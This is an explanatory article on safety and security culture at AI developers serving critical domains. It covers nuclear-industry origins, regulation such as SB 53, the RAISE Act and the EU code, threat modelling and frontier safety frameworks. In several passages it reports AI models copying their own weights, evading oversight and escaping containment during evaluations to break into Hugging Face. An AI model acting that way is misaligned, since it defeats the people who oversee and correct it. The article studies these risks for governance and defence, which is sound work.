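# Safety and security culture in companies that build AI for critical domains

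## What is a safety and security culture, and which AI developers need one?

A safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats the risk of accidental harm, especially when safety takes time or money. A security culture is the equivalent for deliberate threats such as theft, intrusion, sabotage and misuse. Both terms come from older hazardous industries, particularly nuclear power, and researchers and regulators now apply them to companies that build artificial intelligence. Both cultures matter most in critical domains, which are fields such as health, transport, energy, finance and defence where a failure can kill people or halt essential services.

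### From Chernobyl to a definition

The phrase "safety culture" dates from 1986, when a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used the phrase in its report on the meeting that reviewed the accident. The phrase spread through the nuclear industry, though nobody had defined it or explained how an inspector could tell whether a plant had a safety culture. INSAG addressed both problems in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991).

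There the group defined safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues come first and get "the attention warranted by their significance". Under this definition, a plant that doesn't give safety issues that attention has no safety culture. Everyday usage is looser and more convenient, and counts any organisation's habits about risk as its safety culture, whether they are good or bad.

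INSAG divided safety culture into a framework, which managers create, and the attitude of the staff who work within it. Managers write a policy that puts safety above production targets and schedules when they conflict. They make clear who is responsible for what, pay for enough experienced people that nobody has to rush, and set up an internal unit that scrutinises safety work and reports to senior management. Staff are expected to keep asking questions. INSAG considered procedures "not fully adequate if merely practised mechanically".

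### Organisations that avoid accidents, and systems that cannot

Other researchers were asking why some organisations run dangerous technology for years without a disaster. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. In 1999, Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld set out five attributes of what they called high-reliability organisations. The computer scientist Dietterich (2018) summarised the five for an AI audience in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*.

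Such organisations are preoccupied with failure. They study every near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not) and treat a period without problems as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. If a team tested a chatbot for a month and found no faults, it would first suspect its tests. These organisations are also reluctant to simplify, so they keep people with different training who can offer more than one explanation for an odd reading. A nurse and a programmer, for example, may well disagree about why a diagnostic tool went wrong. A small group monitors the whole operation at all times, as a control room does for a power grid. Teams practise responding to surprises, for instance by running drills in which a system they depend on fails. Authority depends more on expertise than on rank, so a junior technician who sees something wrong can halt the work. Everybody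 is told about the anomaly in case the person who understands it works in another department.

The cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis automated defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake and killed everyone aboard. The US Navy then adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis ships, according to Dietterich, who cites Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*.

A safety and security culture depends on people reporting problems, and they won't do that if they will lose their jobs for it. Aviation and medicine have adopted a remedy called just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but still face sanctions for recklessness. For example, if an engineer pastes a live password into a test system and tells the security team the same afternoon, the team thanks her and fixes the system. A colleague who knowingly switches off the monitoring because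 it slowed his work down is not protected. The line between honest mistakes and recklessness is hard to draw, and staff will judge it by how the company treated the last person who reported a problem.

When warnings do arrive but nothing bad follows, people start to treat them as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, but the shuttle kept returning safely, so the damage came to seem familiar and tolerable. The seals then failed on a cold morning. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress that some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk, but the organisation as a whole never put that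 knowledge together.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), published after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow argued that some catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in a sufficiently complex system, and he called such accidents "normal". The parts interact in more ways than designers can foresee, and each added safeguard creates more possible interactions. The high-reliability studies, which were more optimistic, were partly a reply to him.

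Perrow's side can point to accidents in which nothing broke. Kroll and colleagues cite an American healthcare model that picked out patients for extra care, using past medical spending to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias and still missed it, and a better score on the chosen measure would not have helped. But Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that disasters are freak events. They argue that the hazards at Chernobyl, at Bhopal and in the Challenger case were known beforehand, and that social, political and economic pressures kept people from acting on them. Culture plausibly helps with hazards that somebody has noticed, but much less with interactions that nobody has imagined. Theory can't settle how many accidents it prevents overall;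 that requires evidence.

Both sides could agree that some uses should wait. Dietterich's example is face recognition at public events in South Wales. Over 15 deployments, the police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of alarms were wrong. A police force can tolerate this error rate if officers calmly check each alarm. But Dietterich could not imagine any organisational design that would make the same software safe in the body camera of an officer facing someone who may be armed.

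### What changes when someone is trying to break in

The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* describes security culture as the characteristics, attitudes and behaviours that "support, enhance and sustain nuclear security". This wording closely follows the agency's separate definition of safety culture, but security also has to deal with people who adapt. Unlike a faulty rubber seal, a thief can wait for a day when nobody is inspecting. Attackers also study the defences and change their methods, so a test that caught an intruder last year may not work this year, and a lack of recorded breaches may only mean that no competent attacker has tried.

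An AI developer's most valuable target for theft is usually its model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes a hostile non-government group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the target. The code's definition of an insider threat covers disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies and AI models themselves, including a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. Such an escape would be both an accident for the developer and an intrusion for its security team, and a company that keeps its safety and security staff apart could easily have nobody watching for it.

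The two cultures can also conflict. High-reliability organisations share news of an anomaly as widely as they can, while security staff want to tell as few people as possible, because a detailed account of a weakness also shows how to exploit it. California's legislators compromised between these aims in SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials must restrict access to reports about a company's internal use of its models to staff with "a specific need to know". The public gets an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. These restrictions protect secrets, but a rival developer with the same weakness may learn little from the report.

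### How a general-purpose model reaches a hospital

Two kinds of company build AI that ends up in critical domains. Domain developers build systems for one critical use, such as driving a car or reading medical scans. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose models. Domain developers know where their products will run and roughly what a failure there would look like, while frontier developers mostly don't.

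A hospital can come to rely on a frontier developer's model without ever signing a contract with that developer. For example, a software firm might pay for online access to a general-purpose model, build a tool on it that drafts discharge notes from patient records, and sell the tool to the hospital. A mistake by the model could then leave a drug off a patient's medication list, while the developer would see only requests from one software firm among thousands of customers. A power company might come to rely on a model even less formally, if its engineers use a coding assistant to write a script that ends up helping to schedule grid maintenance.

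Evidence of safety from one stage of this chain does not automatically apply to the next. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had worked in a military tanker aircraft. In the airliner, the subsystem differed in ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Similarly, a general-purpose model's good results in its developer's tests are real evidence, but they come from a different setting than the hospital software it is later built into.

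To address this difficulty, the EU code asks developers to consider "other software into which the model may be integrated" when they assess risk, and to cooperate with the firms that build on their models. Developers must also keep a description of how a model fits into larger AI systems, though only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". This qualification is realistic, but it means that developers don't have to describe uses they don't know about.

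Frontier developers and domain developers both need a safety and security culture, for somewhat different reasons. A single fault in a frontier model can reach every product built on it, and the model's weights are worth stealing. A domain developer may be the only party that understands both the software and the setting where it operates, such as a hospital ward or a road. Buyers need this culture too, because "every AI system is deployed by a human organization", as Dietterich puts it, and a hospital that uses a system carelessly can undo the supplier's precautions.

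### Policy, practice and belief

INSAG expected everyone in the industry to read its description of a good safety culture and reply, "But this is what we do already". Its answer was to look for visible signs of the underlying attitudes.

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein refined the method. According to nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, he distinguished the values an organisation professes from how its people visibly behave, and both from the underlying assumptions. He advised looking for places where visible behaviour conflicts with the professed values, then asking what drives the behaviour.

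Applied to an AI company, this gives three layers, each requiring a different kind of evidence. Written policy includes the company's safety framework, a public document that anyone can read, which states which severe risks the company tracks, at what thresholds, and what it will do when a model reaches them. Observed practice is what people do when a test returns a worrying result a week before release. Outsiders learn about it from audits, incident investigations, or leaks. Shared belief is what employees take for granted, such as whether someone who delays a launch gets thanked or quietly sidelined. Only employees can report on these beliefs, and they will do so honestly only if they feel safe.

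A company's high score on one layer is weak evidence that it would score well on the others. Kroll and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance" and of companies that carry out risk-management activities for their own sake, whether or not they reduce risk. A firm can publish an excellent framework and ignore it, while engineers at some small firms are presumably careful but write nothing down.

### What the law now requires

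Much of this was voluntary for frontier developers until recently. In SB 53, the California legislature noted that the major companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Alston Privacy, a law-firm blog).

SB 53 applies to developers of foundation models, meaning general-purpose models trained on broad data, that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. All of these developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, their risk thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights and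 the dangers of using their own models internally. The duty to comply matters most for culture because it requires the company to follow its written policy in practice. The law separately forbids materially false statements about whether the company is doing so.

New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment adopted the computing and revenue thresholds in California's law and much of its wording on frameworks. New York requires faster incident reporting. It also makes large developers disclose their ownership, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state opened its registration website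 on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

Illinois joined them when Governor JB Pritzker signed a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank study of the three state laws, argues that regulation should begin with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Congress may still override the state laws. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would do so and impose a duty of care on AI firms.

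The California and New York laws leave much of the critical-domain problem unaddressed. They do not cover a company whose only product is software that reads chest scans, however large the company grows, because its model is not general-purpose. Medical-device regulators oversee it instead. Even for frontier developers, both laws define catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Smaller harms count as critical safety incidents only in special circumstances, such as injury after a developer loses control of a model or after someone steals its weights. Harm from a model that gave bad dosing advice to one patient at a time would ordinarily not qualify.

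The EU code sets a lower threshold for harm. The serious incidents that a developer must report include a single death, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, that its model led to, even indirectly. The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code, published on 10 July 2025, is one accepted way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the Commission's list of signatories, so they must show compliance another way if they sell advanced models in Europe.

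That chapter concerns only models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote the chapter with 5 to 15 companies in mind, and warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. The Act's underlying duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to gain powers to enforce them, including the power to recall a model, on 2 August 2026.

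### The EU code's signs of a healthy risk culture

California and New York ask large developers for "internal governance practices" and go no further into attitudes. The EU code has a measure devoted to "a healthy risk culture", under which companies must see to it that the people responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The drafters give seven examples of what a healthy culture looks like:

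1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
2. Staff can communicate openly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
3. The people who assess risk have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge it without bias and to discourage excessive risk-taking.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
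5. Staff actually use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and keeps the policy easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate against anyone who, on reasonable grounds, publishes information about systemic risks from its models or passes it to the authorities.

The list covers all three layers, and its anonymous survey is an attempt to measure belief directly, which is rare in AI regulation. The item on reporting channels covers whether people use them, not just whether they exist. But the items are only examples, joined by "and/or", and the measure sets no pass mark. An outsider can quickly check whether a company has posted its whistleblower policy, while the survey results will normally stay inside the company, along with most of the evidence about whether anyone who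 challenged a release decision was listened to.

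## How do developers work out what could go wrong?

Developers usually start with a threat model, which is a structured account of what they must protect, from whom or what, how harm could occur, and what safeguards already exist. Software security engineers developed the method, and medical regulators now expect a threat model from makers of connected devices. A small team can draft one in an afternoon, but it is hard to remember everything that belongs in it and to score events that have never happened.

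### Building a threat model

Suppose a company is building software that examines hospital scans as they leave the scanner and moves the urgent ones to the top of the radiologists' list. A few of the company's engineers meet with a radiologist and someone from the hospital's IT department.

Developers first list the assets they need to protect. For software that sorts hospital scans by urgency, the patients matter most. The order of the scans also matters, because a patient with a bleeding brain may depend on it. The list includes the scans and medical records, which are private, and the model weights and training data, which cost the company a lot of money. It also includes the hospital's image archive, because the software can write to it and so could damage it. In a self-driving car, the equivalent would be the brakes and steering.

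The team then considers who or what could cause harm. A ransomware gang might want money. An insider might have a grudge or want to look at a celebrity's scan. A supplier can do damage accidentally, for example if the scanner's manufacturer ships an update that makes every image slightly brighter. Users get careless, and a radiologist who has found the list reliable for six months may stop checking the bottom of it. The model itself can be wrong or, if it can act on its own, do something nobody asked for.

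For each source of harm, the team traces a route to an asset. The gang could get in through the account that the company's support staff use for remote maintenance. The brighter images would arrive through the scanner's normal connection, without anyone breaking in. Beside each route, the team notes the existing barriers, such as a second login step on the support account or a radiologist who eventually reads every scan. The team can easily overestimate these barriers, and shouldn't assume that a tired radiologist will always notice a mistake at four in the morning.

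Last, the team scores the risk that remains despite the barriers and ranks the threats.

### Three threats to the scan list

In this illustration, the team scores likelihood from 1 (hardly ever) to 5 (probably this year) and severity from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (several deaths), then multiplies the two scores.

| Threat | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Score after the first fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
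| A scanner update changes the images, and the software ranks brain bleeds as routine | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| A ransomware gang enters through the support account and locks the image archive | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| A thief copies the model weights | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The top threat identified at the meeting is a routine update, with no attacker involved. The company had planned to spend its security budget on protecting the model's weights, its most valuable property, but their theft would hurt the company and probably no patients. The engineers therefore build something else before they work on protecting the weights.

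They add a rule that no scan waits longer than an hour, however low the software ranks it. They also add a daily count of the scans marked urgent. If the software normally marks 30 of 200 scans as urgent but marks only 12 on the morning after an update, an alarm sounds and the list reverts to order of arrival. The manufacturer will keep updating its scanners, so the likelihood stays at 4. But a patient whose bleed the software misses now waits at most an hour instead of a night, which cuts the severity to 2 and the score to 8. Ransomware is now the highest-ranked risk, so they next need to keep the support account closed until hospital staff approve a session.

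Multiplying likelihood by severity is crude. It gives a frequent nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a rare catastrophe (1 × 5), so a sensible team reviews every threat of the highest severity, whatever its score. One person's estimate can also change the ranking. If a colleague thinks the likelihood of ransomware is 4, the threat scores 20 and moves to the top. Discussing why she thinks so is probably more useful than the number itself.

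Some developers add a third factor. The chip maker NVIDIA defines risk as "likelihood x severity x observability", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of twelve AI developers' policies by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) for the non-profit SaferAI. Suppose the hospital team scored how hard each failure is to notice, from 1 to 3. Ransomware comes with a ransom note, so it would get 1 and stay at 10. The scanner problem would get 3, raising its score from 16 to 48. But Stelling and colleagues saw no sign that NVIDIA had connected its formula to particular risk scenarios, and there is little to score without them.

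### Checklists, catalogues and security levels

Several public tools help teams avoid forgetting things. The oldest is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of attack, and a team goes through them for each part of its system:

- **Spoofing:** an intruder logs in as a radiologist.
- **Tampering:** someone alters a scan's label so that it drops down the list.
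- **Repudiation:** a member of staff changes a priority by hand and can deny it, because the software kept no log.
- **Information disclosure:** patient records leak.
- **Denial of service:** a flood of junk files stops the list from updating.
- **Elevation of privilege:** someone with a support login gains control of the whole archive.

STRIDE is quick and covers ordinary software well. But the worst threat in the hospital example, the scanner update, doesn't fit well under any of the six headings because it involves no attacker. Microsoft published supplementary guidance for machine-learning systems in 2019, but teams still need to analyze accidents separately.

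MITRE ATLAS is a free catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. It groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, and includes case studies of real attacks and research demonstrations. A team can look up data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, and see how somebody did it. In 2025 MITRE added techniques for attacking AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. MITRE revises ATLAS often, so a team should record which version it used and check its system against the catalogue again when it changes.

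Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in November 2023, and agencies from 16 other countries endorsed it. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They place threat modelling in the design stage, when changes are still easy to make. They also give the supplier most of the responsibility for security. In the hospital example, the company should ship its software with the support account closed, so that the hospital doesn't have to find the setting. The UK government followed with a voluntary code of practice on AI security in January 2025, which the European standards body ETSI turned into a technical specification that year.

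The American research organisation RAND studied a narrower problem in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs; level 2, professionals who attack opportunistically; level 3, criminal syndicates and insiders; level 4, routine operations by leading state agencies; and level 5, those agencies' top-priority operations. The hostile group described in the EU code closely resembles RAND's level 3 attacker.

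The levels give a company a target that outsiders can understand, and they make it harder to call security "strong" without saying against whom. But they only cover theft of the weights, so a company could reach level 5 and still sell an AI scan reader that misses bleeds.

### What frontier developers look for

A frontier developer usually doesn't know that a hospital is using its model, so it can't build the hospital's threat model. Instead, it starts with what the model can do, asks how someone could use those abilities to cause a catastrophe, and writes the results into its safety framework. Most of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues reviewed track two to four kinds of risk.

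OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, in which people can't reliably direct or shut down a model. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026 to explain how the company complies with California's law and the EU code, but kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach. The newer framework's definition of severe harm closely follows California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The threshold was much higher in the version of the Preparedness Framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, where severe harm meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

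Google DeepMind was the only developer in their review to cover all four risk areas the reviewers had suggested: cyberattacks, the same group of weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also considered whether a model might use its reasoning to evade human control. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026, set thresholds for the same kinds of weapons and for automated AI research, and kept cyberattacks under investigation. Meta's framework listed specific catastrophes, including "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" from large-scale fraud. Meta has since added provisions on loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies.

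These lists look similar, but the companies explain poorly why they left out other risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining their omissions. Cohere, a Canadian developer, said it rejected radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating models because it considered the research on their likelihood immature. Immature research could equally be a reason to keep monitoring those risks.

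### From a catastrophe to a threshold

Meta starts with the catastrophes it wants to prevent and works backwards, much as the hospital team does. One is a fully automated break-in at a large company whose software is up to date and whose staff use a second login step. Meta describes how such an attack might proceed, from entering the network to finding and stealing secrets, and then asks which abilities a model would need, such as reliably solving hacking challenges at a professional's level. Meta's commitment to stop development applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, so the company might keep developing a dangerous model because a rival's was already just as dangerous.

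OpenAI describes tiers of ability, then chooses tests that should indicate when a model may have reached the next tier. In biology, a model reaches tier 2 if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The fixed year is useful because if OpenAI compared each model with the latest tools, each could be only a little more helpful than the one before, and none might ever reach tier 2.

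Anthropic and Google DeepMind also tie thresholds to safeguards. Google DeepMind pairs dangerous abilities with RAND's security levels and gives reasons, such as the risk that a thief could use a stolen model to build more powerful ones. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic required protections strong enough that realistic attackers would be "highly unlikely" to consistently extract seriously dangerous help. It also promised a "compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threats.

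Both Anthropic and OpenAI left some room to lower their safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them. This makes some sense, because one company's restraint may prevent little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

### Models that never leave the building

A model can cause harm before any customer uses it, because developers use their unreleased models to write code and run experiments, sometimes with access to valuable systems. California's law therefore requires large developers to address internal use, but some do so more fully than others.

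OpenAI applies its governance framework to released models but only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model evades oversight. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked the company to assess such risks before broad internal use rather than afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, computing environments with restricted outside access. During internal deployment, it tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely. For public release, it adds protection against misuse at scale. Separating the stages suits threat modelling well because the assets and routes change from one stage to the next.

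The same reviewers credited Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its framework. Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed the subject with a threshold for research ability, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Such a model might do most of its harm inside the company, by speeding up development beyond anyone's ability to check it. Meta's framework had a peculiar gap in its coverage of external release, since it promised to stress-test safeguards only for models that Meta was not considering releasing externally.

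### The dispute over numbers

Terms such as "meaningful", "highly unlikely" and "severe" depend heavily on the judgment of the person applying them. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve developers at 10% or less on quantitative capability thresholds. No developer said what probability of a catastrophe it would accept, and none set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help). The reviewers complain that outsiders can't predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word. The Future of Life Institute's panel also asked Anthropic for quantitative thresholds and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable ones.

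The developers' reasons vary. OpenAI treats a test result as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. Its tests can help show that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, so staff make a "holistic judgment" using expert opinion and other evidence. OpenAI also points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that AI is harder to analyse rigorously than aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings "emergent complexity". Google DeepMind sets no criteria for acceptable risk for its misalignment thresholds because it considers the thresholds exploratory. Meta says it hopes that publishing its approach will encourage research on quantifying risks.

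These reasons are fairly persuasive where they concern the probability of a catastrophe. Nobody can calculate a rate of AI-assisted pandemics without a record of them, and an invented figure would look more reliable than it was. A threshold in words can also lead to a decision. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards. An outsider with the same test results, though, might not have known how many systems count as "many".

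The reasons against setting numerical limits are much weaker for safeguards. A company can make a thousand attempts to jailbreak its own model and count how many succeed, so it could commit to a maximum number of successes before release. Companies can also set numerical thresholds for some capabilities. One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

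Numbers also create a risk for the company, because outsiders can see when it fails to meet them. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack abilities, but they don't establish why xAI removed the thresholds. The draft's numbers let outsiders notice a problem they could easily have missed if the framework had described its limits only in words.

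A company could set a precise threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores wouldn't detect this. The best argument for using numbers is that other people can see such a choice and object to it.

### Threats that models often leave out

Developers have thought hard about the theft of model weights, but a spy may only want to overhear conversations. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), on 30 September OpenAI found a recorder in a conference room, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The room had no camera at the time. According to the criminal complaint, cameras elsewhere had filmed an engineer near the room about six times that month, though he was not authorised to use it. Investigators also allege that he used a productivity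 tool to look up meeting rooms and their capacities and calendars.

OpenAI installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed him entering the room and checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

The engineer has pleaded not guilty to recording other people's conversations, and his trial is due to begin in January, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on CNBC. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had conceded they had no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no basis for assuming the investigation was over. A judge granted him $1 million bail on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for Saudi Arabia, according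 to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

Encryption and login checks could not have stopped the recorder from picking up a conversation, whoever planted it. OpenAI's governance framework lists model weights, training data and customer data as examples of critical assets, and describes staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity. It doesn't mention what executives say in meetings, which might include training methods or unfixed security flaws. The company may well have covered this in private documents. But starting a threat model by asking what a rival would like to know would have led to the conference room sooner than starting with where the weights are stored.

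Each alleged warning sign was also ordinary on its own, since many employees look up meeting rooms. Someone would have had to combine the searches with the camera footage to see a pattern, and a company that investigated every such coincidence would soon make its honest staff miserable. A less burdensome response is to restrict and monitor the few rooms where people discuss the most sensitive work.

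Insiders can also take files in more familiar ways. *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, announced an earlier indictment of a Google engineer on four counts of stealing AI trade secrets. Prosecutors alleged he was secretly working for two companies based in China.

Threat models built around computers can overlook violence. STRIDE, for example, has no category for arson. Federal prosecutors charged a man who allegedly travelled from Texas to San Francisco in April 2026 to kill the chief executive of a major AI company. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he threw a Molotov cocktail at a home and tried to set fire to a related business. A company whose safety depends on a few specialists should count them among the assets it protects, first for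 their own sake, but also because losing them could leave nobody able to run the safeguards.

Developers can also identify the right source of harm but underestimate it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. Changes outside the company can make an old risk estimate wrong too, for instance if an attack that once required a rich government becomes affordable to a criminal gang. Ten of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for tracking such changes.

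Frontier developers deliberately exclude some harms from the risks they track. OpenAI and Meta publish their criteria, which include that the harm must be severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. The scattered dosing errors that the state laws mostly don't cover would probably not meet these criteria either, because patients received bad advice long before chatbots existed and each error is small compared with a pandemic. It is reasonable for frontier developers to focus on catastrophes, but the hospital's software supplier then has to find the dosing errors itself and shouldn't rely on a frontier developer's threat model to do so.

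Risks that nobody has named yet are even harder to identify. All twelve developers scored 10% or less for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming, in which people or AI models play the attacker, might reveal some, and NVIDIA may test for "emerging risks". None describes a deliberate search.

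## What testing happens before a system is released?

A threat model is partly guesswork, and testing helps a developer learn which guesses were right. Companies usually test the ordinary software first, then measure what the model can do, attack it and its safeguards, bring in outside testers, and release it gradually. In practice these steps overlap, and a company should repeat them when the model changes.

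### Ordinary software tests

Most of an AI product is ordinary software and has the same kinds of faults. The company that sorts hospital scans can run automatic tools that search its code for known flaws, then hire penetration testers, who try to break in as a criminal would. They might find that the support account still accepts its factory password, or that changing one digit in a web address brings up another hospital's patients. Such mistakes are common and usually cheap to fix before release.

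To check whether the software misses brain bleeds, which penetration testing doesn't reveal, the company runs it on old scans that doctors have already diagnosed. These scans preferably come from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, since the software may otherwise do well only because it has learned the quirks of one scanner. Old scans can't show how well the software will work after a future scanner update.

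Frontier developers also have to secure the tests themselves. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began during internal cybersecurity evaluations, when models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI now has its strongest models test its containment continually.

### Measuring dangerous abilities

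A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. In cybersecurity, testers might put the model in a copy of a company's network and see whether it can break into the main server. In biology, they might ask it to solve laboratory problems that normally require years of experience, or compare how novices perform with and without its help.

Fixed questions can miss what happens in a real project, so OpenAI also asks specialists to devise their own tests. Biologists worked through complete scenarios of their own with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this as a check on its estimates of how far a model could help a motivated novice. The scores still depend on experts' opinions of what a novice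 could do, and experts may forget how much they know that a novice doesn't.

All these results depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Testers can give a model better instructions, more time, useful tools, extra training or more attempts. Repeated attempts matter because an attacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked needs only one success. If a model breaks into the test network in 5% of its attempts, a tester who runs the test once will probably record a failure. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 40% in ten attempts and over 99% in a hundred.

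Testers can also mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. If a model declines to design a pathogen, its safeguards have worked, but the tester still doesn't know how much it knows about pathogens. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones.

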